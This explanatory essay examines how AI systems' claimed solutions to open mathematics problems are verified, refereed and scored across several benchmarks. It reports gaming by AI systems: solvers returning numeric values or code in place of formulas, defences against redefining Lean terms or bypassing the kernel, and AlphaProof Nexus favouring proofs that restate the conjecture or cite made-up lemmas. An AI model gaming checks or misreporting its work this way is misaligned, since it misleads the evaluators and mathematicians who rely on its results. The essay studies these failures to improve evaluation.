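A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Until August 2026 nobody had found one with 668 rows. Trying every possible grid is hopeless, but a program can quickly test a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

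HorizonMath consists of problems like this. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 113 problems, including ten with known solutions that serve as a calibration set. Most problems require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. Others require an object that has certain properties or one that beats a published record.

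One of these numbers, about 1.77425, is an integral from a paper on spinors. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the formula Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula matches the integral to 140 digits, and the benchmark normally requires 20. A 20-digit match doesn't prove that a formula is correct, but an unrelated formula would match that many digits only about once in 10²⁰ tries.

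Cheating is a bigger danger than coincidence. A solver can return the decimal value itself, or a program that computes the integral numerically, and match every digit without finding a formula. An LLM judge therefore screens each answer for forbidden operations. This changes the results a great deal:

| System | Accepted | Right number, but rejected by the LLM judge | Total without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
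| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Without the LLM judge, the second system would have scored more than twice as high as the first. The order of these two systems therefore depends partly on the judge, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can make mistakes in both directions. The top score of 13 out of 113 consists of seven calibration problems and six of the 103 unsolved ones. Experts did confirm the six solutions to previously unsolved problems.

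FrontierMath: Open Problems has a custom verifier for each problem. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on similar problems with known solutions, and counts an AI solution in its main chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Some verifiers provide strong evidence instead of proof. For example, a program can check that a new method factors certain large numbers quickly, but not that it would work on all numbers.

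A verifier can still fail to recognize a correct solution. Because of this risk, Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026, the knot problem and one that asked for surfaces with many singular points. A month earlier, it had noticed that the surface verifier couldn't handle one type of construction. After the July removals, it also dropped a problem about Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, which are numbers from representation theory, because it was no longer confident that any counterexample was small enough for the verifier to check.

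A verifier also can't accept a proof that the object doesn't exist. Epoch AI estimates, from "very rough guesses" about each problem, that 10–40% of the benchmark's problems are unsolvable as posed. If so, even a perfect solver could complete only 60–90% of them. When mathematicians accept a proof that a problem is unsolvable, Epoch AI will mark the problem as solved by AI if the proof came mainly from AI, and remove the problem if the proof came mainly from people.

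### Formal proofs in Lean

FrontierMath Erdős and OEIS Open state each conjecture in Lean and accept a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still solvable. The only unsolvable conjectures are those that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove.

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof is valid, but a valid proof of the wrong theorem is useless. FrontierMath Erdős therefore uses Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean. As Adamczewski and Bloom explain, the evaluator keeps a trusted copy of the conjecture, and Comparator does the following:

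1. It compiles the trusted copy and the submission separately, each in an isolated environment.
2. It checks that the submitted theorem is identical to the trusted one, along with every definition the theorem uses. Otherwise a solver could redefine "Sidon set" so that no set qualified, which would make any claim about all Sidon sets trivially true.
3. It checks that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", but treats the gap as an extra axiom, so Comparator rejects the proof.
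4. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again, in case code in the submission bypassed the kernel during compilation.

The solver works in a separate container without internet access, and only the text of its proof leaves that container. The solver would therefore gain nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean or Mathlib.

OEIS Open originally used SafeVerify, an older checker with the same purpose. Adamczewski later ran Claude Opus 4.8's submissions through Comparator. Comparator accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected for lack of computing resources, but it rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. The score fell from 147 to 144 out of 492, so the choice of checker made little difference to the result.

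Lean is more likely to cause the opposite error, in which a correct argument gets no credit. If the argument relies on a standard theorem that Mathlib lacks, the solver must first prove that theorem in Lean, which may take more work than the new mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that, for this reason, their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, although mathematicians often think this leaves nothing more to say about the original conjecture.

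### When the formal statement is wrong

Comparator can't detect a misformalization, because the error is in the trusted copy. As SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about OpenAI's ten results in August, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) provides the best data on these errors. The paper describes a library of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations and sorted them into six types.

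| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket compared each term of a sequence with infinity, when the problem was about the sequence's upper limit. |
| Semantic | 103 (35%) | A definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. Lean also counts the zeros above the highest power, so no polynomial qualified. |
| Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | A problem asks whether a certain graph exists, but the Lean version fixed the set of points in advance. |
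| Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | A problem about the numbers from 1 to N doesn't mention that N has to be large. |
| Reporting | 15 (5%) | A 1969 paper repeated a problem from 1968 but left out "at most". |
| Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | The source of Erdős problem 728 was itself wrong or clearly not as intended. |

The first three types, 87% of the total, arose when someone translated a clear statement into Lean. The others came from the source, and an expert in Lean who doesn't know the field could easily miss them. Fixing them can improve the original problem. For example, attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 showed that it needed several extra conditions.

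To catch errors, contributors prove simple facts about each new definition. They also have automated provers attempt the library's statements, because an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often reveals a mistake. An audit of 100 statements still found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were valid problems of similar or greater difficulty, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so a solver could get credit for proving less than the source problem requires.

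Weakened statements are easier to solve, so they probably make up more than three in 100 of the solved problems. For OEIS Open, people reviewed all 44 conjectures that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had solved earlier and found no misformalizations. If 7% of such solutions were based on faulty statements, there would be only about a 4% chance of finding none in a sample of 44. But nobody has reviewed the rest of the benchmark in this way, and Adamczewski thinks some statements are probably wrong. FrontierMath Erdős took 50 of its 68 statements from Formal Conjectures. AI tools wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each of them.

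### Expert referees

The First Proof project has mathematicians review solutions much as they would for a journal. These reviewers can judge work in fields that Lean barely covers. But the people who wrote the problems have already solved them, so a success shows that an AI system can do research-level work but doesn't settle an open question.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June 2026 batch, for which mathematicians contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. An expert checked each proof, and the contributors tried their problems on several public models, none of which solved any of the final ten. Four systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and the other three were harnesses (programs that call a model many times) built by academic teams.

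Two or three referees read each of the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written it. The possible grades were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject", and the first two counted as passes. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without another review. A correct and comprehensible proof had to get at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written.

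Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass, and two others had a submission that needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the tenth, a question in metric geometry. The referees also caught several serious errors. One submission tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer, and another relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample.

They also noticed things that Lean cannot check. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent proof by Richard Schwartz. One submission followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels, without citing it. It still passed because the mathematics was correct.

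Refereeing takes a lot of work. The solutions often explained routine steps in detail but rushed through the hardest ones, and Harvard FAS reports that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Referees' verdicts can also be less clear-cut than Lean's. For example, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with "six or seven" basically correct answers.

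In October, 30 reviewers graded five systems on ten new problems, this time with proofs of up to 12 pages and penalties for wrong answers. The table compares the results First Proof (2026) published with those from June.

| System | Correct in June | Cost in June | Correct in October | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | 7 of 10 | $3,186 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
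| OpenAI's model without a harness | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| System based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | Not tested | – | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

ProofCouncil, which used GPT-6 Astra in October, solved nine of the ten problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. ProofCouncil cost 52 times as much. With only ten problems, a gap of nine to seven could easily be chance, but a gap of seven to zero almost certainly isn't. The improvement since June is harder to interpret because the problems changed along with the models. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

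### Results on OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős

The two Lean benchmarks use similar checks, but their scores are very different. OEIS Open Lite is a random subset of OEIS Open that is cheaper to run.

| | OEIS Open | OEIS Open Lite | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | 492 | 100 | 68 |
| Budget per conjecture | $50 | $200 | $300 |
| Best score | Claude Opus 4.8: 30% | Claude Fable 5: 44% | GPT-6 Astra: 3% |
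| Other scores | GPT-5.5: 26%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 22% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 43%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 29% | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% |

On the full OEIS set, Claude Opus 4.8 solved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, which had solved 9% with a much more elaborate search. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference on the Lite set.

Claude Fable 5 scored 44% on one benchmark and 0% on the other mainly because the problems were chosen differently. Gemini selected conjectures for their suitability to automated provers, while Bloom selected problems for their difficulty. The gap is too large to be bad luck. If Claude Fable 5 had a 44% chance of solving each of Bloom's 68 problems, the probability of failing on all of them would be less than one in a quadrillion. It would therefore be equally misleading to say that Claude Fable 5 can solve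 44% of open problems or that it can't solve open problems.

The benchmarks also do not separate Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol. On OEIS Open Lite their scores differ by one conjecture, and each score has a standard error of about five percentage points. On FrontierMath Erdős both scored zero, which shows only that the problems were too hard for them at that budget.

Reported costs can also mislead when they leave out failed attempts. Adamczewski reports that Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it solved. Counting failures, the cost per solved conjecture was about $127 if every failed attempt used its full $50. GPT-6 Astra's cost per solved problem on FrontierMath Erdős, including failures, is about $10,000.

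One of the two problems GPT-6 Astra solved, number 74, concerns infinite graphs that are almost bipartite. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough to give connected points different colours. In the graphs considered here, any n points can be made bipartite by deleting at most f(n) of the edges between them, where f(n) grows without limit but extremely slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grows. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours always suffice if f(n) grows slowly enough. The other problem, number 126, concerns the product of all sums of two different numbers from a set. GPT-6 Astra proved Erdős's conjecture about how the minimum number of different primes dividing this product grows with the size of the set.

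By 29 October, about two months after the list was published, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had solutions. That figure combines different systems, budgets and numbers of attempts, possibly with human help, so it is not the score of any model. Epoch AI keeps the official benchmark runs separate from its other attempts and from outside solutions, many of which came from OpenAI's October release.

### Whether 2 of 68 is better than 0 of 68

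GPT-6 Astra ranks first on FrontierMath Erdős because it solved two problems and the other models solved none. Suppose it were no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and two of their combined 136 attempts happened to succeed. The chance that both successes belonged to GPT-6 Astra would be

(68/136) × (67/135) ≈ 0.25

The chance that both belonged to GPT-5.6 Sol would be the same, so equally good models would produce a gap this large about half the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and it gives a p-value of about 0.5. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, which would have required a score of at least six to zero.

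Including the other three models doesn't help much. If two successes fell at random among all 340 attempts, both would go to the same model about 20% of the time.

Repeated runs provide better evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets or different settings. The table includes the benchmark run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
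|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 (the Erdős–Sós conjecture) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problems 74 and 126 stand out partly because GPT-6 Astra solved them in the benchmark run, so it is fairer to exclude that run. Without it, there were five successes in five attempts on problem 74 and three in three on problem 126. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would succeed five times in a row only about 3% of the time, but three times in a row 12.5% of the time, so the evidence for problem 126 is weaker. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

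All ten of these successes cost less than $300, and every success on the other three problems cost more. GPT-6 Astra would therefore probably solve the same two problems if someone repeated the benchmark.

These runs also strengthen the comparison with the other models as a group. On problem 74, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all five additional runs, while the other four models each tried once and failed. If all nine runs had the same chance of success, the five successes would all be GPT-6 Astra's in only one of 126 cases. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol alone still rests on one failed run. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on problem 74 five more times would cost at most $1,500, and if it failed every time, the p-value for that problem would be about 0.002. This would be much stronger evidence than the present scores, but only about one problem.

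### Budgets and retries

A fixed budget makes scores comparable only if every model gets the same one. OpenAI had not published prices for GPT-6 Astra when the test was run, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The actual prices were about twice as high, and unsuccessful runs that seemed to cost $300 had cost $545–572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore recalculated the costs and excluded a disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405. With that disproof, GPT-6 Astra's score would have been three of 68. The correction is imperfect because the model was shown the wrong remaining budget and might have spent differently with the right one, but repeating the whole test would have been expensive.

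Larger budgets usually raise scores. On OEIS Open, success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, raising the budget from $50 to $200 would add about six points, so the 14-point gap between the best scores of 30% and 44% probably also reflects a stronger model and chance differences between the two sets of conjectures.

Retries can have an even larger effect. A model with a 33% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has an 80% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. FrontierMath Erdős and the OEIS benchmarks allow one attempt per problem, while FrontierMath: Open Problems allows four.

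Across all its attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 Erdős problems, or 7%. Reporting only this figure would more than double its score. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Of the other 63 problems, 56 received two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and none succeeded.

Choosing the best attempt by hand adds another difficulty. For some problems in First Proof's first batch, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presents the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". OpenAI acknowledges that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. For the next batch, First Proof ran every system itself.

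Developers can also gain an advantage from access to the checker. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers for FrontierMath: Open Problems, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. A company with the verifiers can test as many candidate solutions as it likes before announcing one. A correct solution is still a real result, but readers can infer little about the success rate unless the company also reports its failed attempts.

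### Retired problems and credit

Once AI or a person solves a problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI retires it, because later solutions would no longer be discoveries. Later models therefore cannot earn credit for problems that an earlier model solved, and Epoch AI does not publish percentage scores for individual systems. A problem that asks for a new record counts as solved once a solution beats the original record, even by a little.

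FrontierMath Erdős keeps its solved problems, since models trained before a solution appeared can still attempt them fairly.

Evaluators also have to decide who gets credit. In August 2026, Epoch AI ruled on two problems on consecutive days:

- On 11 August it marked the M23 problem, which asks for a polynomial with a particular group of symmetries, as solved by humans. People and AI had worked on it together, and one of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to separate their contributions. Epoch AI required the core ideas to come unambiguously from AI.
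- On 12 August it marked the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI, although the announcement credited three people and Claude. It called the decision provisional, in case the people turned out to have contributed significantly to the main ideas.

Both rulings follow the same rule, but they depend heavily on how the solvers describe their own work, so the AI looks more capable when solvers are modest about their contribution.

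In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for joint work, which is more informative than labeling every result as either human or AI. However, Epoch AI suggests counting these joint results as AI solutions when an analysis uses only two categories. A collaboration that counted as a human success in August could therefore count as an AI success in September, without any new information about the mathematics. Studies of AI progress over time can avoid this problem by applying one rule to all results.

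### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October differs from a benchmark because the company chose the problems, ran the model and announced the results itself. It did disclose that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. The model had results on 372 of them, a success rate of about 9.3%. Nobody could calculate a success rate for the company's ten results in August.

The 372 include partial results. Counting only the 63% that OpenAI describes as full solutions gives about 234 problems and lowers the success rate from 9.3% to 5.9%. That difference is larger than the sampling error, which would be only about one percentage point in either direction if the 4,000 problems were a random sample.

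The standard of checking also matters. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but that as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Grossman (2026) reports in *Mathslopapocalypse* that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 others within a day. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722 papers, which is a minimum for the share with errors because nobody could have read them all so quickly. However, an error that the authors can repair doesn't make a result false.

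OpenAI's model produced apparent solutions or progress on about one in 11 of the problems it was given. This ratio doesn't mean that AI can solve 9% of all open problems, because a different selection could give a very different rate. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had previously announced a rate of 45%. The drop to 9% doesn't show that its models got worse, since both the problems and the computing power may have changed.

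The ratio also leaves out the cost. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100–$1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost the same, the total including failures was about $1,100–$11,000 for each of the 372 results, or $1,700–$17,000 for each full solution. GPT-6 Astra's $10,000 per solution on FrontierMath Erdős falls within the range for full solutions, but this doesn't show that the two systems are equally efficient, because Bloom's problems may be harder and every solution had to be in Lean.

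A fair comparison would require OpenAI's model to attempt all 68 of Bloom's conjectures under the same rules. The October release solved many of them, but nobody can turn those solutions into a score without knowing which of the others the model tried, how often, and at what cost.

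## Model opinion, calibration and measured correctness

Anyone can check a model's confidence that a proof is correct against a record of successes and failures, but before checking its confidence that one problem matters more than another, someone must decide what counts as a success.

### Probability calibration and the Brier score

Some judges attach a probability to each verdict, such as 90% confidence that problem A matters more than problem B. A judge's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence turn out to be right. Measuring this requires an independent answer to check each verdict against. Scale calibration, which only adjusts the judges to one another, doesn't require such answers.

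Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of problems, is 90% confident every time, and agrees with a panel of experts on 70 pairs. The judge is overconfident, and the Brier score measures the cost. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the verdict matched the experts and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Each of the 70 matches adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the 30 misses adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is (0.7 + 24.3)/100 = 0.25.

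If the judge lowers its confidence to 70%, it becomes calibrated to the experts and its score improves to 0.21. But it still makes the same choice in every pair, so it disagrees with the experts on the same 30, and a ranking fitted to its choices doesn't change. The adjustment also provides no evidence that the experts were right about the 70 pairs where it agrees with them.

A judge can be calibrated but useless. One that tosses a coin for every pair and always reports 50% confidence will match the experts about half the time, so its confidence is accurate. The third judge in the table agrees with the experts as often as the first two, but it is more useful because its confidence varies, which lets users see which verdicts to rely on.

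| Judge | Matches with the experts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confident on all 100 pairs | 70 | No | 0.25 |
| 70% confident on all 100 pairs | 70 | Yes | 0.21 |
| 90% confident on 50 pairs, 50% on the other 50 | 45 + 25 = 70 | Yes | 0.17 |
| 50% confident on all 100 pairs | 50 | Yes | 0.25 |

A judge's confidence can be right on average but wrong for close pairs, which determine the order of neighbouring problems. Suppose a judge matches the experts on 90% of pairs that are far apart in importance but only 50% of close pairs. If the two kinds are equally common, a constant confidence of 70% is right on average, but too low for the distant pairs and too high for the close ones. An evaluator should therefore report calibration separately for each kind. That takes more than 100 pairs, since 70 matches out of 100 are compatible with a long-run rate from about 61% to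 79%.

### Stand-ins for importance

Evaluators can check whether a proof is correct, and by the end of 2027 they can check a forecast that someone will solve a problem by then. They have no such check for whether the Collatz conjecture is more important than a technical question in algebraic geometry. They can only compare a judge's verdicts with a proxy for importance, so a judge that does well is calibrated to the proxy and not necessarily to importance itself.

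Expert panels are the obvious choice, but experts disagree. Suppose 60% of mathematicians would choose A in each of many pairs. Two random mathematicians would then agree on only 52% of the pairs (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always names the majority's choice would match a random mathematician 60% of the time, so it would seem to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. A majority vote of five experts helps, but it would still choose A only 68% of the time.

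Few mathematicians know two distant fields well enough to compare problems from both, so a panel may rely on the problems' fame when an evaluator most needs its expertise. Agreement between a model and a panel is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model learned from mathematicians' writing. If an influential survey overrated a problem, the model and the panel may both repeat the error.

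Another stand-in is later influence, such as the number of papers that use a solution. Measuring it doesn't require anyone's opinion, but it can take decades to appear and exists only for solved problems, which are an unusual group. It also depends on how the problem was solved. A proof that applies known techniques in a clever way may lead to little further work, while a different proof of the same theorem might have founded a field. If companies choose targets from a published ranking, the ranking can also create the attention that later seems to confirm it.

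Influence is hard to measure even for a narrow set of problems. To estimate how much attention the OEIS conjectures had received, Adamczewski counted the encyclopedia's references and searched a database of papers for the sequence numbers. He had to restrict some searches to mathematics because a number such as A051293 can also be an identifier in another discipline. Even then, a paper may cite a sequence without discussing the conjecture about it. He also had to exclude references to Google DeepMind's own solutions, which had already begun to appear in the encyclopedia and would have increased the apparent attention to the conjectures they solved.

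An evaluator could avoid the wait by having models rank problems that were open in 1980 and comparing the ranking with what happened afterwards. The test would need a model trained only on text from before 1980, because current models' training data includes the later outcomes. Such a model would probably be much weaker than the judges whose rankings people want to test.

Using several stand-ins is better than using one, especially if they have different weaknesses. However, fame affects both panels and citations, so a ranking by fame could do fairly well on both.

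### Choosing among proofs in the Open Proof Corpus

Opinions about proofs are much easier to test, because someone can check the proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen human judges, who had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect.

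In one experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then chose the one it judged best. A single proof was correct 26% of the time. The chosen proof was correct 36% of the time when o4-mini rated each proof separately and chose from the top-rated ones, and 47% of the time when it compared the proofs in pairs. The best version of pairwise comparison fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. With separate ratings, the choice stopped improving after about five proofs, but with pairwise comparison it kept improving as more were added.

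This is good evidence for pairwise comparison, because the judge's preferences predicted correctness better than its separate marks did. But 53% of the winning proofs were wrong. The ranking puts one proof first even when all eight proofs of a problem are wrong, so first place alone is no reason to believe a proof.

Models were also fairly good at assessing single proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human grade on 85.4% of 293 test proofs, or 88.1% when it judged each proof five times and took the majority. Two human judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had graded, so the human grades also contain errors. Dekoninck and colleagues calculate that this level of agreement implies each person is wrong about 5% of the time, if their errors are independent. On the same assumption, Gemini was wrong on about 11% of proofs when it judged each one once, and about 8% when it took the majority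 of five judgments.

Most models were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly and 85–88% of other models'. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged o4-mini's proofs more accurately than o4-mini did (87% against 81%), so a different judge might have done better than 47% in the selection experiment.

The scores also depended on what was checked. On problems with a final answer, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer about equally often. Also requiring a correct proof reduced Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

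### Screening answers to unsolved questions

The competition problems had known solutions, and about 43% of the proofs in the corpus were correct. Correct answers to open problems are far rarer, which makes the same judge much less useful. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If 430 of 1,000 proofs are correct, the judge accepts 387 correct proofs and 57 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted proofs are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts 18 correct proofs and 98 wrong ones, so only 16% of the accepted proofs are correct.

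Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, ran into this difficulty with 500 unanswered questions, mostly about science or mathematics, from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Language models answered the questions, and other model runs screened the answers before people looked at them. The screening runs tried to infer the question from the answer, checked for factual and logical errors, and judged whether the answer was correct and complete. An answer had to pass every stage.

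To test different screeners, Nie and colleagues used 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key. Their figures imply that about 65 of the answers were correct. The most precise screener, which required two models to agree, accepted 40 answers, of which 16 (40%) were correct. Forty answers picked at random would have contained about five correct ones, so a reviewer who read only the accepted answers would find correct ones about three times as often. However, the screener also rejected 49 correct answers. Its verdicts were right 85.4% of the time, while rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a screener when most answers are wrong.

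The screener passed answers to 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. By September 2025, people had checked answers to 91 of these and found correct ones for ten, or 11%. A common failure was citing references that don't exist, which the screener had no good way to detect. The 11% is probably too low for the whole group, because wrong answers are easier to confirm than correct ones and so were more likely to be among those checked. The share for all 144 could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 53 questions had a correct answer, to 44%, if all of them did.

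Nobody systematically checked the rejected answers. On the exam questions, the kind of screener that Nie and colleagues used by default accepted only 34% of the correct answers. If it did equally well on the unsolved questions, it rejected about 19 correct answers in addition to the ten it accepted. This is a rough guess, but it shows that the number of answers that pass screening can be higher or lower than the number that are correct.

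Nie and colleagues also used six screeners to rank five models by their number of correct exam answers. Four of the five models ranked first with at least one screener, and only the strongest screener reproduced the true order. Simpler screeners tended to overrate answers from their own model or others by the same developer. These results are a strong argument against ranking AI systems on open problems by another model's opinion of their solutions.

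The project's website therefore ranks models by the number of answers that people have verified. The leaderboard in UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* covers nine models and ten solved questions, the same total as in the paper. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate in screening, with 88 of 500, but was sixth on the leaderboard because it had no verified answers. DeepSeek R1 passed on only 11 questions but ranked higher because it had one verified answer. GPT-5 may have had none only because nobody had checked its answers, so the leaderboard partly measures where volunteers spent their time. All the models are now old, and current screeners may be much better.

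### Ratings inside AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses model opinion in a safer way. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't show which of two incomplete proofs is closer to success. Gemini 3.0 Flash therefore ranks incomplete proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these rankings into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, to decide which proofs to develop further (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*).

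The search succeeds only when Lean accepts a proof with no gaps, so an inaccurate rating can waste computing time but can't produce a false success. The system resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems this way, and experts then confirmed that each formal statement matched the original conjecture.

The failed searches show why the final check is necessary. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated incomplete proofs for a sample of problems that the system didn't solve. Many contained an unproved lemma that was the original conjecture slightly reworded, so the rest of the proof achieved almost nothing. The system did this even when told not to. Other highly rated proofs relied on lemmas that the system had made up but described as known results. A judge that compares proofs by plausibility could easily prefer these to a genuine attempt with several smaller gaps.

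It isn't clear how much the ratings helped. A basic version of the system, with no ratings and no shared pool of incomplete proofs, also solved all nine Erdős problems. The full system was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the other problems compared. It could also call AlphaProof, a specialized prover, so its advantage on those two problems may not come entirely from the ratings. The comparison also favours the full system because it includes only problems that the full system had solved.

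Adamczewski's results on the OEIS conjectures suggest the same conclusion, since the simple agents that outperformed AlphaProof Nexus had no internal ranking. However, those agents used models that were two or three months newer.

### Six claims from 20 conjectures

From 890 conjectures in recent papers, one model picked the 20 it rated most tractable. Another model, GPT-5.4, produced claimed solutions to six of those 20: two proofs and four counterexamples.

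The researchers who built the dataset had an AI coding agent translate six of the 20 attempts into Lean, and four of the translations compiled. In one of the failures, the agent seems to have found a mistake in the original argument. GPT-5.4's clearest counterexample, to a conjecture from a 2025 machine learning paper, was too hard for the agent to translate.

There are six claimed results, four of which have Lean code that compiles. The researchers aren't experts in the fields concerned, and they say they verified neither the written proofs nor whether the Lean statements match the conjectures. Lean will also compile a file that contains gaps, so compiling doesn't show that a proof is complete. The evidence therefore doesn't yet establish how many conjectures were solved.

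GPT-5.4's success rate also doesn't show whether the tractability ratings were accurate, because it tried only highly rated conjectures and there is no success rate on low-rated ones to compare. An evaluator could test tractability ratings, though not importance ratings, by giving the solver the same budget for 20 conjectures with high ratings and 20 with low ones, and checking every claimed solution.

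### Penalties for wrong answers

Model answers rarely include an admission of failure. Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues analysed, only 114 contained one, and 109 of those came from o3. The grading did not reward such admissions, since they counted as incorrect, just as wrong proofs did. With open problems, referees have to spend time on every wrong proof, so evaluators have reason to discourage them.

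One way is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −c for a wrong one. A solver that is right with probability p can expect

p − c(1 − p)

points for answering. This is more than zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, a solver should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

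Smaller penalties suit multiple-choice tests. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes a scoring rule that subtracts 1/(N − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with N options. With four options, the penalty is a third of a point and the confidence threshold for answering is 25%, so a random guess gains nothing on average. The same penalty would do little to deter a solver from submitting a doubtful proof.

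Penalties work only if the solver can estimate its own chances of being right. With a penalty of 1, a solver that is 90% confident but right only 40% of the time will answer every question and lose 0.2 points per answer on average, so it would do better not to answer. Here, unlike in judgements of importance, better calibration directly improves a score based on correctness.

First Proof introduced negative scoring in its October test so that systems would give no answer rather than a wrong one. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so good writing could not make up for an error. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which reports another AI system's results on the same problems, states that scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, a problem without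 a submission scored 0, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. If every solution scored either −1 or 1, answering would raise a system's expected score only when its chance of being correct was above 50%. The exact threshold depends on how referees used the scores in between.

Siege, a system from Anthropic based on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. MerLean, an academic harness, got four right. The table shows what the totals would be if every submission had scored either 1 or −1 and the other systems had answered all ten problems. The real totals differ because referees could also give scores between −1 and 1.

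| System | Correct | Declined | Total with +1, −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize (based on Kimi K3) | 0 | 0 | −10 |

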